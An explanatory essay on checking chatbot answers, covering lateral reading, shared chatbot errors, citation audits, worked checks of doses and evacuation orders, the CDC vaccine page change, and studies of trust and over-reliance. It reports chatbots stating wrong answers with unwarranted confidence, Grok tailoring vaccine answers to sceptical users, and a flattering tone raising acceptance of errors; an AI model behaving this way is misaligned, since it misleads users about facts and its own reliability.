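Lateral reading means judging an unfamiliar website by what others say about it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University described the method in 2017 after watching professional fact-checkers, historians and students assess websites. The historians and students mostly stayed on the page and were often fooled by a professional design or an official-sounding name. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to find out who ran the site. In one task, participants compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, with the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that had broken away from it. Many of the students thought the small group's page was more reliable.

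To read laterally, someone searches for the organisation's name, excludes results from its own site, and looks for what newspapers, regulators and professional bodies have written about it. This takes a minute or two, needs no medical knowledge, and gives a novice the evidence about credentials and interests that Goldman recommends. But a reputable organisation can still publish a mistake, so the reader also has to compare the details.

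Search results may begin with an AI summary. In *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, Huo (2026) reports on a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. So a web search isn't automatically a better check than a chatbot, especially for readers who stop at the summary.

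### Why a second chatbot is a weak check

Checking an answer with another company's chatbot may not catch a mistake, because both models may have learned from the same pages or retrieved the same one. Suppose two models each get 10 questions in 100 wrong, and on five of these they repeat the same mistake from the same web page. If their other errors fall on different questions, the models will agree on 90 answers, and five of those will be wrong. Agreement therefore reduces the chance of an error only from 10% to about 5.6%. Disagreement is more informative, because it means at least one answer is wrong.

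Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found shared errors of this kind in 2026. Starting in February, it asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims it was about to fact-check, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. It recorded 33 of these before its own articles appeared. In 12 of the 33, models from at least two companies made the same mistake. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok both described a video of Spanish football fans as a protest in Albania against a land sale. Two models are unlikely to have invented the same protest independently, so both probably repeated a false caption.

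In another 18 entries only one company's models were wrong, and in the last three the companies' models made different mistakes. Asking a second chatbot might therefore have exposed many of the errors, but when chatbots agreed, a user would have had no way to tell whether they were right. Repeating the question later didn't always help either. Some Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth as real after Full Fact published its correction, and Grok corrected one error about New York's mayor but added another.

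Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Both objections matter for the error rate. Even without them, an AI's performance on hoax pictures would be a poor guide to its performance on questions about doses.

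Shared errors also occur in medicine. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* describes a hoax in which people published papers about an invented eye condition. The papers named a university that doesn't exist and included the line "this entire paper is made up". Within weeks, chatbots were suggesting the condition to users who described their symptoms. Someone who checked one chatbot against another could have received the same false diagnosis from both.

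### How well AI citations hold up

A citation can fail because the page doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the claim. Both problems were common in early 2025. *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* (Nolan, 2025) reports on a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers gave eight AI search tools passages copied from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools were wrong on more than 60% of the queries overall, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. They also made up some of the links. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 replies.

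The *BMJ Open* audit, also from February 2025, asked five chatbots for scientific references to support their health answers. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the median reference list was 40% complete, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. Both tests are old, and recalling a reference is harder for a model than linking to a page it has just retrieved.

Retrieval makes an AI less likely to cite an invented page, but a real page may still not support the claim. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited systems including Perplexity, Bing Copilot, YouChat and GPT-5 in August 2025. The share of citations that were accurate ranged from 40% to 68% across three AI search engines, and from 31% to 79% across six other set-ups, most of them deep research agents, which read many pages and write a long report.

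Other tests have produced better figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of 100 difficult research tasks, in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. It also cites a 2026 benchmark based on requests from Perplexity users, in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The benchmarks used different tasks and scoring methods, so these figures don't show whether citations got better or worse between 2025 and 2026.

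Even when each citation is 94% likely to be right, a long answer may well contain a wrong one. If each of ten citations has an independent 94% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 54% of the time. At 78%, the figure falls to 8%. Hardly anyone will open ten links, which is another reason to properly check the one claim that matters.

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that as research agents searched more deeply, their citations became less factually accurate, while surface measures of citation quality held steady. A reader who only clicks a link to check that the page is on the right subject would miss these errors. It is safer to search the page for the number or drug name and read the sentences around it. If a reference has no link, searching for its exact title will usually show whether it exists.

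### Three checks from start to finish

Suppose a parent in New Zealand asks about paracetamol for a child with a fever, and the chatbot suggests 8 mL. The parent needs to check whether this child can have 8 mL of this liquid now. The manufacturer is responsible for the dose, and its leaflet is in the box, so the parent doesn't need a link.

The parent weighs the child (14 kg) and reads the strength on the bottle (250 mg per 5 mL). The leaflet's table for that strength gives 4 mL for a 14 kg child. The chatbot's answer of 8 mL is the right volume for the weaker liquid, so it was probably based on the wrong strength.

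The parent still has to check the remaining details against the leaflet, which gives the shortest time between doses and the most doses allowed in 24 hours, and warns against giving other medicines that contain paracetamol. If the child's grandmother gave a dose two hours ago, it is too soon to give even 4 mL. A parent who has lost the leaflet can read the name and strength from the bottle to a pharmacist. If the child has already had the 8 mL, the parent should call a poison centre or health helpline without waiting for symptoms.

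A drug interaction is harder to check because no single leaflet covers the whole question. The man whose mother takes warfarin wants to give her one ibuprofen tablet, and the chatbot told him a single low dose is fine. He should read the leaflets for both drugs, since the makers are responsible for those warnings, and then ring the pharmacy that supplies the warfarin, using the number on the label.

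He may not find the word "warfarin" in the ibuprofen leaflet, because many leaflets refer to "anticoagulants" or "blood-thinning medicines". Whichever term it uses, the leaflet tells people on these medicines to ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking ibuprofen. That disagrees with the chatbot's answer, so she shouldn't take the tablet yet. If neither leaflet had mentioned the combination, he would still need to call, since a leaflet can't list every medicine or take account of an old stomach ulcer.

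On the phone, he reads out everything she takes, including what she buys without a prescription. If the chatbot suggested more paracetamol instead, he should check that too, because taking it regularly for several days can strengthen warfarin's effect. An AI answer can easily omit precautions like this. In October 2024, BMJ Group described a test of Bing Copilot on 50 common drugs. The answers were 77% complete on average, but only 23% complete for the question of what to consider when taking the drug. Newer models may do better, but a pharmacist can ask about the rest of her medicines.

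An evacuation order leaves much less time to check an answer. Suppose a family in California smells smoke, and a chatbot tells them that their area is under an evacuation warning, not an order. They need to check whether an order covers their address now. Law enforcement, usually the county sheriff, issues evacuation orders in California, so the family opens the county's emergency page from a bookmark or turns on local radio.

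The family looks up their own address on the map, because a town can contain several evacuation zones. They also compare the wording and time of the chatbot's answer with those of the county's notice. A warning means that people should get ready and anyone who needs extra time should leave, while an order means that everyone should leave immediately. If the county raised the warning to an order at 3:40 p.m. and the chatbot's information dates from 3:10, its answer is out of date and dangerous to follow. The family should leave by the route officials have kept open.

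If the county's page won't load, they should leave anyway, because an unnecessary drive does them little harm. They should also leave if they can see flames, whatever they read or hear. Once they are somewhere safe, they can find out whether the order covered their street.

### When the official source is out of date or disputed

The procedure assumes that the official source is right, and the simplest exception is an outdated page. Most official pages show the date of their last review, which a reader can compare with the date on the packet or the bulletin. If a web page and the leaflet in the box give different doses, the leaflet is usually the better guide, because it came with that particular bottle. A pharmacist can confirm which is current.

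Checking an answer against its source is harder when the responsible body changes its advice for political reasons. On 19 November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its page on vaccines and autism. The earlier version of *Autism and Vaccines* told parents that "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". In the new version, the CDC said the evidence does not justify denying a link, because studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines cause autism. It also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link.

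The heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" stayed, but with an asterisk. The CDC explained in a footnote that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee. The chair was Bill Cassidy, a doctor whose approval had been critical to Robert F. Kennedy Jr. becoming health secretary. Kennedy had promised him that such statements would stay. The CDC later replaced the footnote with one stating that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism.

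The arguments on the new page are weaker than its opening suggests. The page reports that reviews found no association between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism, with a high strength of evidence, but it includes the objection that the studies were observational. For some other infant vaccines, it quotes reviews that found too little evidence either way. This fairly describes those reviews' conclusions about the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine. But no study can rule out every possible effect, so the fact that a link hasn't been ruled out is not a reason to suspect one.

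The page also cites a large Danish study that found no increased risk of developmental disorders from the aluminium in vaccines. It picks out one result from the study's supplementary figures, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium in children born between 2007 and 2018. When researchers make many comparisons, a few will show a raised risk by chance, so one such result can't outweigh the overall finding.

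Medical bodies objected at once. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, called the evidence against a link "clear and unambiguous" in CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. CIDRAP News counts 40 high-quality studies since 1998, by independent researchers in seven countries, covering 5.6 million people. Debra Houry, the CDC's chief medical officer until August 2025, said the agency's scientists had no part in the change. Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group that Kennedy founded, welcomed it.

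On 20 November, medical, public health and patient organisations called the idea of a link between vaccines and autism outdated and disproven (American College of Physicians, *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups*, 2025). Autism and disability organisations followed six days later with their own statement (AUCD, *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page*, 2025). The dispute has since changed which sources doctors recommend. Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, reports that many pediatricians no longer feel able to send families to the CDC for information, and that some are writing their own.

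Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that President Trump ordered a reduction in recommended childhood vaccines on 10 August 2026, although Kennedy's research programme had still not produced evidence of a link between vaccines and autism.

If Houry is right, the new page fails the first condition for an authoritative source, because the people with the expertise didn't write it. The page still had the same CDC name and web address, so a reader who checked only those would not have noticed the change.

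### How chatbots answer the vaccine question

Most chatbots have continued to give the answer the evidence supports. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven myths, and all three consistently rejected them, though often in language that was hard to read. In an informal test in October 2026, described in *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*, Ross (2026) asked whether the measles vaccine can cause autism, and ChatGPT answered that the best available evidence shows that it does not. ChatGPT also resisted requests for arguments to use against a doctor who recommended the vaccine.

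In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), another AI model scored six systems' answers on vaccine safety from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 (fully matching the scientific consensus). When users gave no information about their views, Grok scored lowest at 6.98, compared with 8.44 for Claude and at least 9.62 for GPT, DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemma. Grok's average fell to 5.21 with users who described themselves as strongly sceptical of vaccine safety, and to 3.71 with moderately sceptical users. A parent who is already worried about vaccines could therefore get a worse answer from Grok than one who isn't.

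A reader who compared ChatGPT's answer with the CDC page and followed the page would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Telling a chatbot to use only government websites could cause the same mistake. The American government launched a chatbot of this kind, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder notes that the chatbot's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. She asked it 37 questions and found that it got some things right and others wrong.

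The chatbot has sometimes contradicted the government that built it. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that it corrected the president's claim that the country requires 72 injections for children. But on launch day it stopped answering a question about grocery prices for several hours. A day later it declined to answer a question about fraud in the 2020 election that it had answered before, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It is unclear whether officials caused that change. People could compare the old and new CDC pages because copies of both survive, but they can check how a chatbot's answers have changed only if users saved the earlier ones.

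### When authorities disagree

When authorities disagree, it helps to check first whether they are answering different questions. The British and Irish paracetamol charts, for example, differ slightly because one goes mainly by age and the other by weight. If the disagreement is real, it is reasonable to prefer the position shared by several bodies that don't answer to the same government or company, provided they can cite evidence for it. A sudden change in a body's position is suspect if the body cites no new study or if its own experts reject it.

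The CDC page does badly by this rule. Doctors' organisations, autism groups and ECRI, an independent patient-safety organisation, rejected it, and ECRI listed reviews that found no association. The CDC also contradicted itself. The Washington Times (2025) found that the agency still told parents on another page that studies "continue to show no relationship between vaccines and autism". The underlying studies also support the critics. KFF's *Different State Regulatory Approaches Reflect Open Questions About AI Mental Health Tools* describes a study of more than 2.5 million children that found no association between the first MMR dose and autism, though it didn't specifically examine the second.

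This doesn't make everything the CDC publishes unreliable. When ChatGPT recommended two doses of measles vaccine in Ross's test, it cited the CDC's advice. A reader has reason to doubt the pages the dispute affects, and should judge the others individually.

The rule has limits. Organisations that rely on the same studies are not fully independent, so the number of separate research teams behind a statement matters more than the number of organisations that signed it. Authorities can also all be wrong at once. In the 1970s, experts in many countries recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts, which increases the risk of sudden infant death, and a parent who compared their advice would have found little disagreement. Few parents can judge the studies themselves, so most will need a doctor to explain them. Some questions also have only one authority, such as whether the sheriff has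 ordered a street to evacuate, which only the sheriff's office can confirm.

Waiting until the authorities agree can be dangerous too. Pennsylvania had recorded more than 1,000 measles cases in 2026 by early October, and postponing the vaccine leaves a child without its protection. Parents who are unsure can take both versions of the CDC page to their child's doctor and ask what new evidence would justify the change.

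## How people decide whether to trust a chatbot's answer

People have little reason to check an answer they already believe, so they may miss its errors. How strongly people believe an answer often has little to do with how likely it is to be right.

### Measuring trust and reliance

Engineers dealt with the problem of trust in autopilots and factory controls long before chatbots existed. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. People may trust a system and still not rely on it, for example when they have no time to switch it on.

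Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads people to misuse a system. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't step in when its automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

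Someone who is 90% sure of every reply from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time is calibrated on average, but can't tell the right replies from the wrong ones. In Lee and See's terms, this person's trust lacks resolution. Lee and See also want trust to be specific to what the system is doing. For example, a walker might trust a chatbot on what causes tides but not on when they occur.

Reliance is easier to count than trust. Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that a person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right answers that a person rejects. Suppose a chatbot gives three people the same 100 answers, of which 90 are right:

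| Person | Right answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 87 | 8 | 3% | 80% | 89 |
| Ben | 80 | 1 | 11% | 10% | 89 |
| Carla | 90 | 10 | 0% | 100% | 90 |

Anna and Ben both make 89 correct decisions, but Anna accepts eight wrong answers and Ben only one. Carla accepts every answer and makes the most correct decisions of the three. Her approach is fine for questions about washing jeans, but Ben's is much safer for questions about doses, even though he rejects seven more right answers than Anna does. People usually look up an answer after rejecting it, so those seven mistakes mean about seven more label checks for Ben. Anna and Ben would look the same in a study that reported only the share of correct decisions.

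### How often people check

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults in May 2025 who used AI at least once a month. Of these, 947 said they checked some answers but not others, 39 said they never checked, and 14 said they always did.

Users surveyed about why they double-checked a chatbot's answers could choose several reasons. 58.5% wanted accurate information for themselves, and 52.2% wanted to be sure before passing it on. Only 38.9% said they checked because the subject was important or high-stakes, although stakes are the best guide to which answers need a check. Some of the others may also check more when more is at stake.

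People most often checked answers by looking for more information online, opening the sources the chatbot gave, and seeing what other people had written. Fewer compared several chatbots or asked the chatbot how confident it was. About four in five had noticed at least one inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days, and 95.4% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge an answer's accuracy.

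People don't always do what they say they do in surveys. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded what 199 people did. Each person answered six hard multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen, and that answer was wrong for about half of them. People could click a button to search the web, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

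Eighty-two people visited at least one ordinary website for every question. Another 63 didn't visit one for any question, though some of them consulted another AI. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Whether the chatbot was right made no significant difference to whether they looked, so people checked from habit rather than because a wrong answer made them suspicious. One participant explained, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it." The questions were trivia, and people who agree to install tracking software may not be typical, but the split between people who always checked and people who never did is wide enough to deserve attention.

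People who trusted chatbots more accepted more of their answers, whether right or wrong. People also accepted more answers of both kinds when they felt familiar with the topic, and rejected more of both when they thought a question was too hard for a chatbot. These feelings did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

People who consulted more AI sources scored higher, while visits to ordinary websites didn't predict a better score. Yazan and colleagues conclude that checking with other AI tools can be a good strategy, which seems to contradict the evidence that a second chatbot is a weak check. But a given person did no better on the questions where they used other AI sources more than usual, so the higher scores may reflect the kind of people who use several AI tools rather than what those tools told them.

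Web pages also disagree on the answers to these questions. For example, one was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The answer is a tigress from Champawat in India, but chatbots sometimes answer with the mosquito. Nobody is responsible for keeping that fact right, whereas a parent with a question about a dose can check the manufacturer's leaflet.

### What makes a wrong answer convincing

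A factory operator usually learns what a machine can and can't do before working with it. Gulati and Oliver point out that chatbot users get no such training, and argue that users' trust comes instead from the chatbot's fluent writing, humanlike manner, consistent replies and ease of use. They suggest thinking of a chatbot as a skilled salesperson working for the company that runs it. Their paper presents an argument, not an experiment, but several experiments support parts of it.

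In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can tell from an AI's explanation that its answer is wrong. They showed 301 people in the United States answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They then compared every right answer with every wrong one and counted how often people were more confident in the right one. Guessing would score 50%, and people scored 59% to 60% when they read the models' ordinary explanations.

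A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and these hidden probabilities were a better guide to whether an answer was right than the text people read. Steyvers and colleagues scored the probabilities in the same way and got 75% to 78%. People who thought they knew more about a subject were no better at judging the answers. The result fits the Oxford trial, in which users chose among a chatbot's suggestions only slightly better than chance.

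Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes. People scored 54% on the same measure when explanations ran to roughly 65 to 115 words, and 57% when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", in about nine words. That difference could easily be chance.

People also overestimated how often the models were right. With GPT-3.5, their estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too high. That figure probably exaggerates the everyday problem, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low. As a result, the models got only 50% to 63% right, and anyone used to a more accurate chatbot would guess too high. People could also barely tell the right answers from the wrong ones, which is harder to explain by the choice of questions.

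The same weakness appears with medical answers. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected 150 patients' questions, with doctors' replies, from the online health service HealthTap. GPT-3 answered the same questions, and four physicians judged how accurate its answers were. In one experiment, 96 people then rated a mixture of answers without knowing who or what had written them:

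| Answer | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | Called it valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's | 3.85 | 3.68 | 81% |
| AI, high accuracy | 4.26 | 4.00 | 95% |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.06 | 3.85 | 87% |

People seemed to trust the doctors' replies and the less accurate AI answers about equally, since the differences between the two could be due to chance. In another experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and they were roughly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

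One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. The AI said the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". A layperson could easily take that hedge as a sign that the answer was careful.

However, the study's title overstates its evidence. An answer counted as low accuracy if most of the four physicians answered "maybe" or "no" when asked whether it was accurate. Three "maybes" and one "yes" were enough, so some of these answers may have been incomplete rather than dangerous. The doctors had also written their replies in a hurry. One reply about taping fingers has several spelling mistakes, and people found the doctors' replies harder to understand than the AI's, so they were partly rating the writing. Newer models make fewer mistakes than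 GPT-3, which is now very old, but they also write better, so their remaining mistakes may be no easier to notice.

A friendly tone may also make people more willing to accept a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues gave about half of their participants a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high for the warm version as for the neutral one. But the warm tone didn't significantly change how many questions people got right or how often they checked. Agreement could rise without accuracy falling because each question had three wrong options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another.

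The evidence on tone is modest. Its effect was only just statistically significant, and was not significant when the analysis also included the chatbot's right answers. Only seven people mentioned tone when explaining their decisions, so if it influenced the others, they probably didn't notice.

### When a source seems to support a wrong answer

Doctors can make the same mistake. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer and its cited sources. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could change their own.

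The AI helped a great deal overall. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But their decisions depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one source supported the AI:

| Physician's view of the sources | Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
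| At least one supports the AI | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the AI | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%) when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong answer, compared with two of 25 (8%) when no source seemed to support it. The rise in average accuracy doesn't show this difference, just as Anna's 89 correct decisions don't show the eight wrong answers she accepted.

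Sources are still useful. When most of the physicians rating a question thought a source supported the AI's answer, the AI was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% on the other questions. The dangerous group is also small, at 23 cases. And because the physicians judged the sources themselves, the study can't show that a supportive source changed their minds. A physician already half persuaded by the answer may have read the source more generously.

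Still, these people were trained and had already reached the right answer themselves. A parent asking about a dose usually has neither advantage, so the leaflet in the medicine box is a better check than a link that seems to support the chatbot's answer.

### Warnings and confidence labels

Many chatbots display a short warning such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou and colleagues compared such a warning with a set of cards that each explained one risk with an example. In one example, a person mentions planning a family with a "partner", and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband.

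Among the 500 people in the experiment, those who read the cards rated their trust in AI for health information at 2.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.13 for those who saw only the short warning. The difference is 0.45 standard deviations (*d* = -0.45), close to what researchers usually call a medium effect. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than general cards did. Explaining how language models work didn't clearly lower it further.

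But the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI. People who read them rated their confidence in that decision at 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for the others, and the difference could be due to chance.

More confidence wouldn't necessarily have been better. People who saw only the short warning were already confident, and many of them may have had no good reason to be. Participants also weren't asked to accept or reject a particular answer, so the experiment can't show whether the cards improved decisions. If Anna became suspicious of everything, she would accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

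There are some signs that the cards moved people towards the specific trust that Lee and See recommend, rather than only making them more suspicious. Readers became less inclined to prefer AI over a web search for medical questions and for help in living with a condition, but their preferences for lifestyle advice and companionship hardly changed. People who already understood AI better felt surer of their decisions after reading the cards than similar people who hadn't read them. Those who understood it less started with more trust and lost more, which brought the two groups' levels of trust closer together, but they felt no surer of their decisions.

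Unlike a general warning, a confidence label describes one particular answer. In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people a single screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a medicine for high blood pressure. Some people saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one. Some screenshots had a confidence label, a percentage or a list of sources, and the researchers assigned high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was correct.

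The labels made little difference. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. They rated right answers only slightly higher than wrong ones, at 3.78 and 3.63. Yet the wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the dose in the right answer.

People were more sceptical of the medical answers whatever the label. Among those who saw some indication of confidence, the average rating was 3.60 for medical answers and about 3.74 for the other two subjects. This caution is sensible and might lead someone to check an answer, but it applied about equally to the right dose and the wrong one, so it didn't help people recognise the error.

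Labels may have so little effect partly because people interpret them differently. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users. Some took "85% confident" to mean that the answer had an 85% chance of being right. Others thought that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the source. One believed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so the user didn't need to. Someone who believes this will check least when the label shows high confidence, which is dangerous if the label is wrong.

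Confidence labels can work better when they match the model's actual uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", then looked only at the cases where this wording matched the model's internal probability. In those cases, people estimated more accurately how likely an answer was to be right, and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

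Their own answers didn't improve, though. When people departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find the right one, because they had no source to check. A warning is much more useful to a parent who has the leaflet at hand.

### Friction, highlighting and feedback

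Designers have also tried to make people more careful by adding friction, an extra step between the answer and the decision. For example, a chatbot might ask people for their own answer first, or explain how to work something out without giving the result. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which steps like these reduced over-reliance, though the benefit varied by task and by person.

Friction works even when the model has no sign that it is wrong. But it also slows people down when the answer is right, and a chatbot that required extra effort for every recipe would soon lose its users, so friction is best suited to serious questions. People can also add friction themselves, for instance by writing down the dose on the label before they ask a chatbot to explain it.

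Highlighting marks the doubtful parts of an answer, such as "8 mL", in a different colour, which could show readers what to check. Warren and colleagues describe one experiment in which highlighting made answers easier to verify, and another in which it reduced over-reliance but led people to reject more correct answers. Highlighting also depends on the model's uncertainty, so if the model assigns a high probability to a wrong dose, that dose will have no highlight and may look safer than the highlighted words around it.

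Feedback on whether an earlier answer was right has the strongest effect on trust. When Warren and colleagues told people that the answer they had just read was wrong, trust in the chatbot fell by an average of 1.42 points on the five-point scale. It rose by 0.45 points when the answer was right. After this feedback, the kind of label people had seen no longer affected their trust. In a much smaller test, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (*CRiDiT*, 2026) also found that corrections reduced users' excess trust in all six cases they observed.

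A large change in trust isn't always an improvement. One wrong answer about a house plant is weak evidence that a chatbot will get physics questions wrong, and someone who stops using the chatbot altogether has gone from misuse to disuse. Warren and colleagues didn't test whether people made better decisions about the next answer. Feedback is more likely to help if people remember what kind of question the chatbot got wrong.

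For a serious question, friction is the safest of these methods because it doesn't depend on the model detecting its own uncertainty or on somebody having already noticed a mistake.

### Why rare errors teach slowly

Everyday use gives people feedback too, but most of it comes from right answers. If a chatbot is wrong once in 200 answers, someone who asks it 50 questions has about a 78% chance (0.995⁵⁰) of seeing no errors. Most people who ask that many questions could therefore tell their friends that it has always been right for them. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, a person would have to ask about 600 questions, which takes nearly 20 months at one a day.

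The calculation assumes that people notice every error. If they notice only half, the chance of noticing none in 50 questions rises to 88%. Someone who follows an answer with a slightly wrong dose and comes to no harm may count that answer as another success.

Only some of the questions people ask are about safety, so people learn even less from experience about how well a chatbot answers those. Suppose five of the 50 questions are about safety, and the chatbot gets one in 20 safety questions wrong, ten times its overall rate. The chance that all five answers are right is still 77%. A person could easily come to trust the chatbot about doses because it has answered well about recipes. And when the company replaces the model, even accurate memories of the chatbot's mistakes are about the old model.

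People can get feedback faster by asking questions whose answers they already have. A walker could ask a chatbot for the times of high water on ten past days and compare them with the official table. If the chatbot gets one time in five wrong, it has only about an 11% chance of getting all ten right, so the test will probably reveal the problem. But a chatbot that gets one in 20 wrong would pass about 60% of the time, and even that error rate is far too high for someone about to cross a causeway. Failing the test is a good reason to stop using a chatbot for tides, but a walker whose chatbot passes still needs the official table.

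So neither past experience nor how an answer looks is a good signal of when to check. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, most people who looked things up did so for every question. Few people would keep doing that for questions about jeans and pillows, but they might keep up a habit of checking only certain kinds of questions. For example, a parent can decide in advance to read the label on the bottle whenever a question involves a dose, no matter how convincing the answer is or how many earlier answers were right.

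## Where companies, lawmakers and courts have drawn the line

In most of their rules, AI companies and lawmakers separate general information from advice for a particular person. For example, explaining what ibuprofen is for is general information, while telling a man that his mother can take it with her warfarin is advice.

### Rules for people who build on the models

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from building or offering AI tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Customers also may not imply that the AI holds professional credentials, or automate high-stakes medical actions without human review.

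These rules bind the people who use OpenAI's models but don't limit what ChatGPT itself will say. A start-up that sells an app for working out children's doses would need to involve someone like a pharmacist. A parent who asks ChatGPT to work out a child's dose isn't offering a tool to anyone, so the rule doesn't seem to apply.

The previous version caused confusion because it barred the "provision" of such advice. When it appeared in October 2025, people on LinkedIn claimed that ChatGPT could no longer answer medical questions. OpenAI replied that the model's behaviour hadn't changed, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*. In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson read the wording as an attempt to limit liability for answers ChatGPT would keep giving.

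Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that Google and Anthropic protect themselves in a similar way. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted there, thinks people have some responsibility to understand that a chatbot is "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser". Her view is reasonable for an adult who accepted the terms, but it is a poor answer when a child who never agreed to them gets the wrong dose.

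Anthropic's *Usage Policy* treats a medical recommendation as high-risk if it diagnoses a condition, changes a medicine or its dose, or interprets symptoms to triage someone. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. The reviewer remains responsible for its accuracy, and the recipient must be told that AI produced it. These requirements don't cover general information given "without applying it to the individual's circumstances", or help in understanding what a professional has already advised.

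This rule is probably for businesses, because the duty to disclose the AI's role makes sense only when somebody passes the AI's advice on to someone else. Read literally, though, it could require a parent who asks Claude about a dose to find a pharmacist before reading the reply. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* describes an earlier version that applied only to output that consumers see. The current version also covers decisions about people, such as a patient's place on a waiting list.

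Anthropic's exemption resembles the sorting question of whether the right answer depends on the person, but a general answer can still do harm. For example, a chart that gives 8 mL for a 14 kg child is general information, but a parent who follows it with the stronger liquid would give too much.

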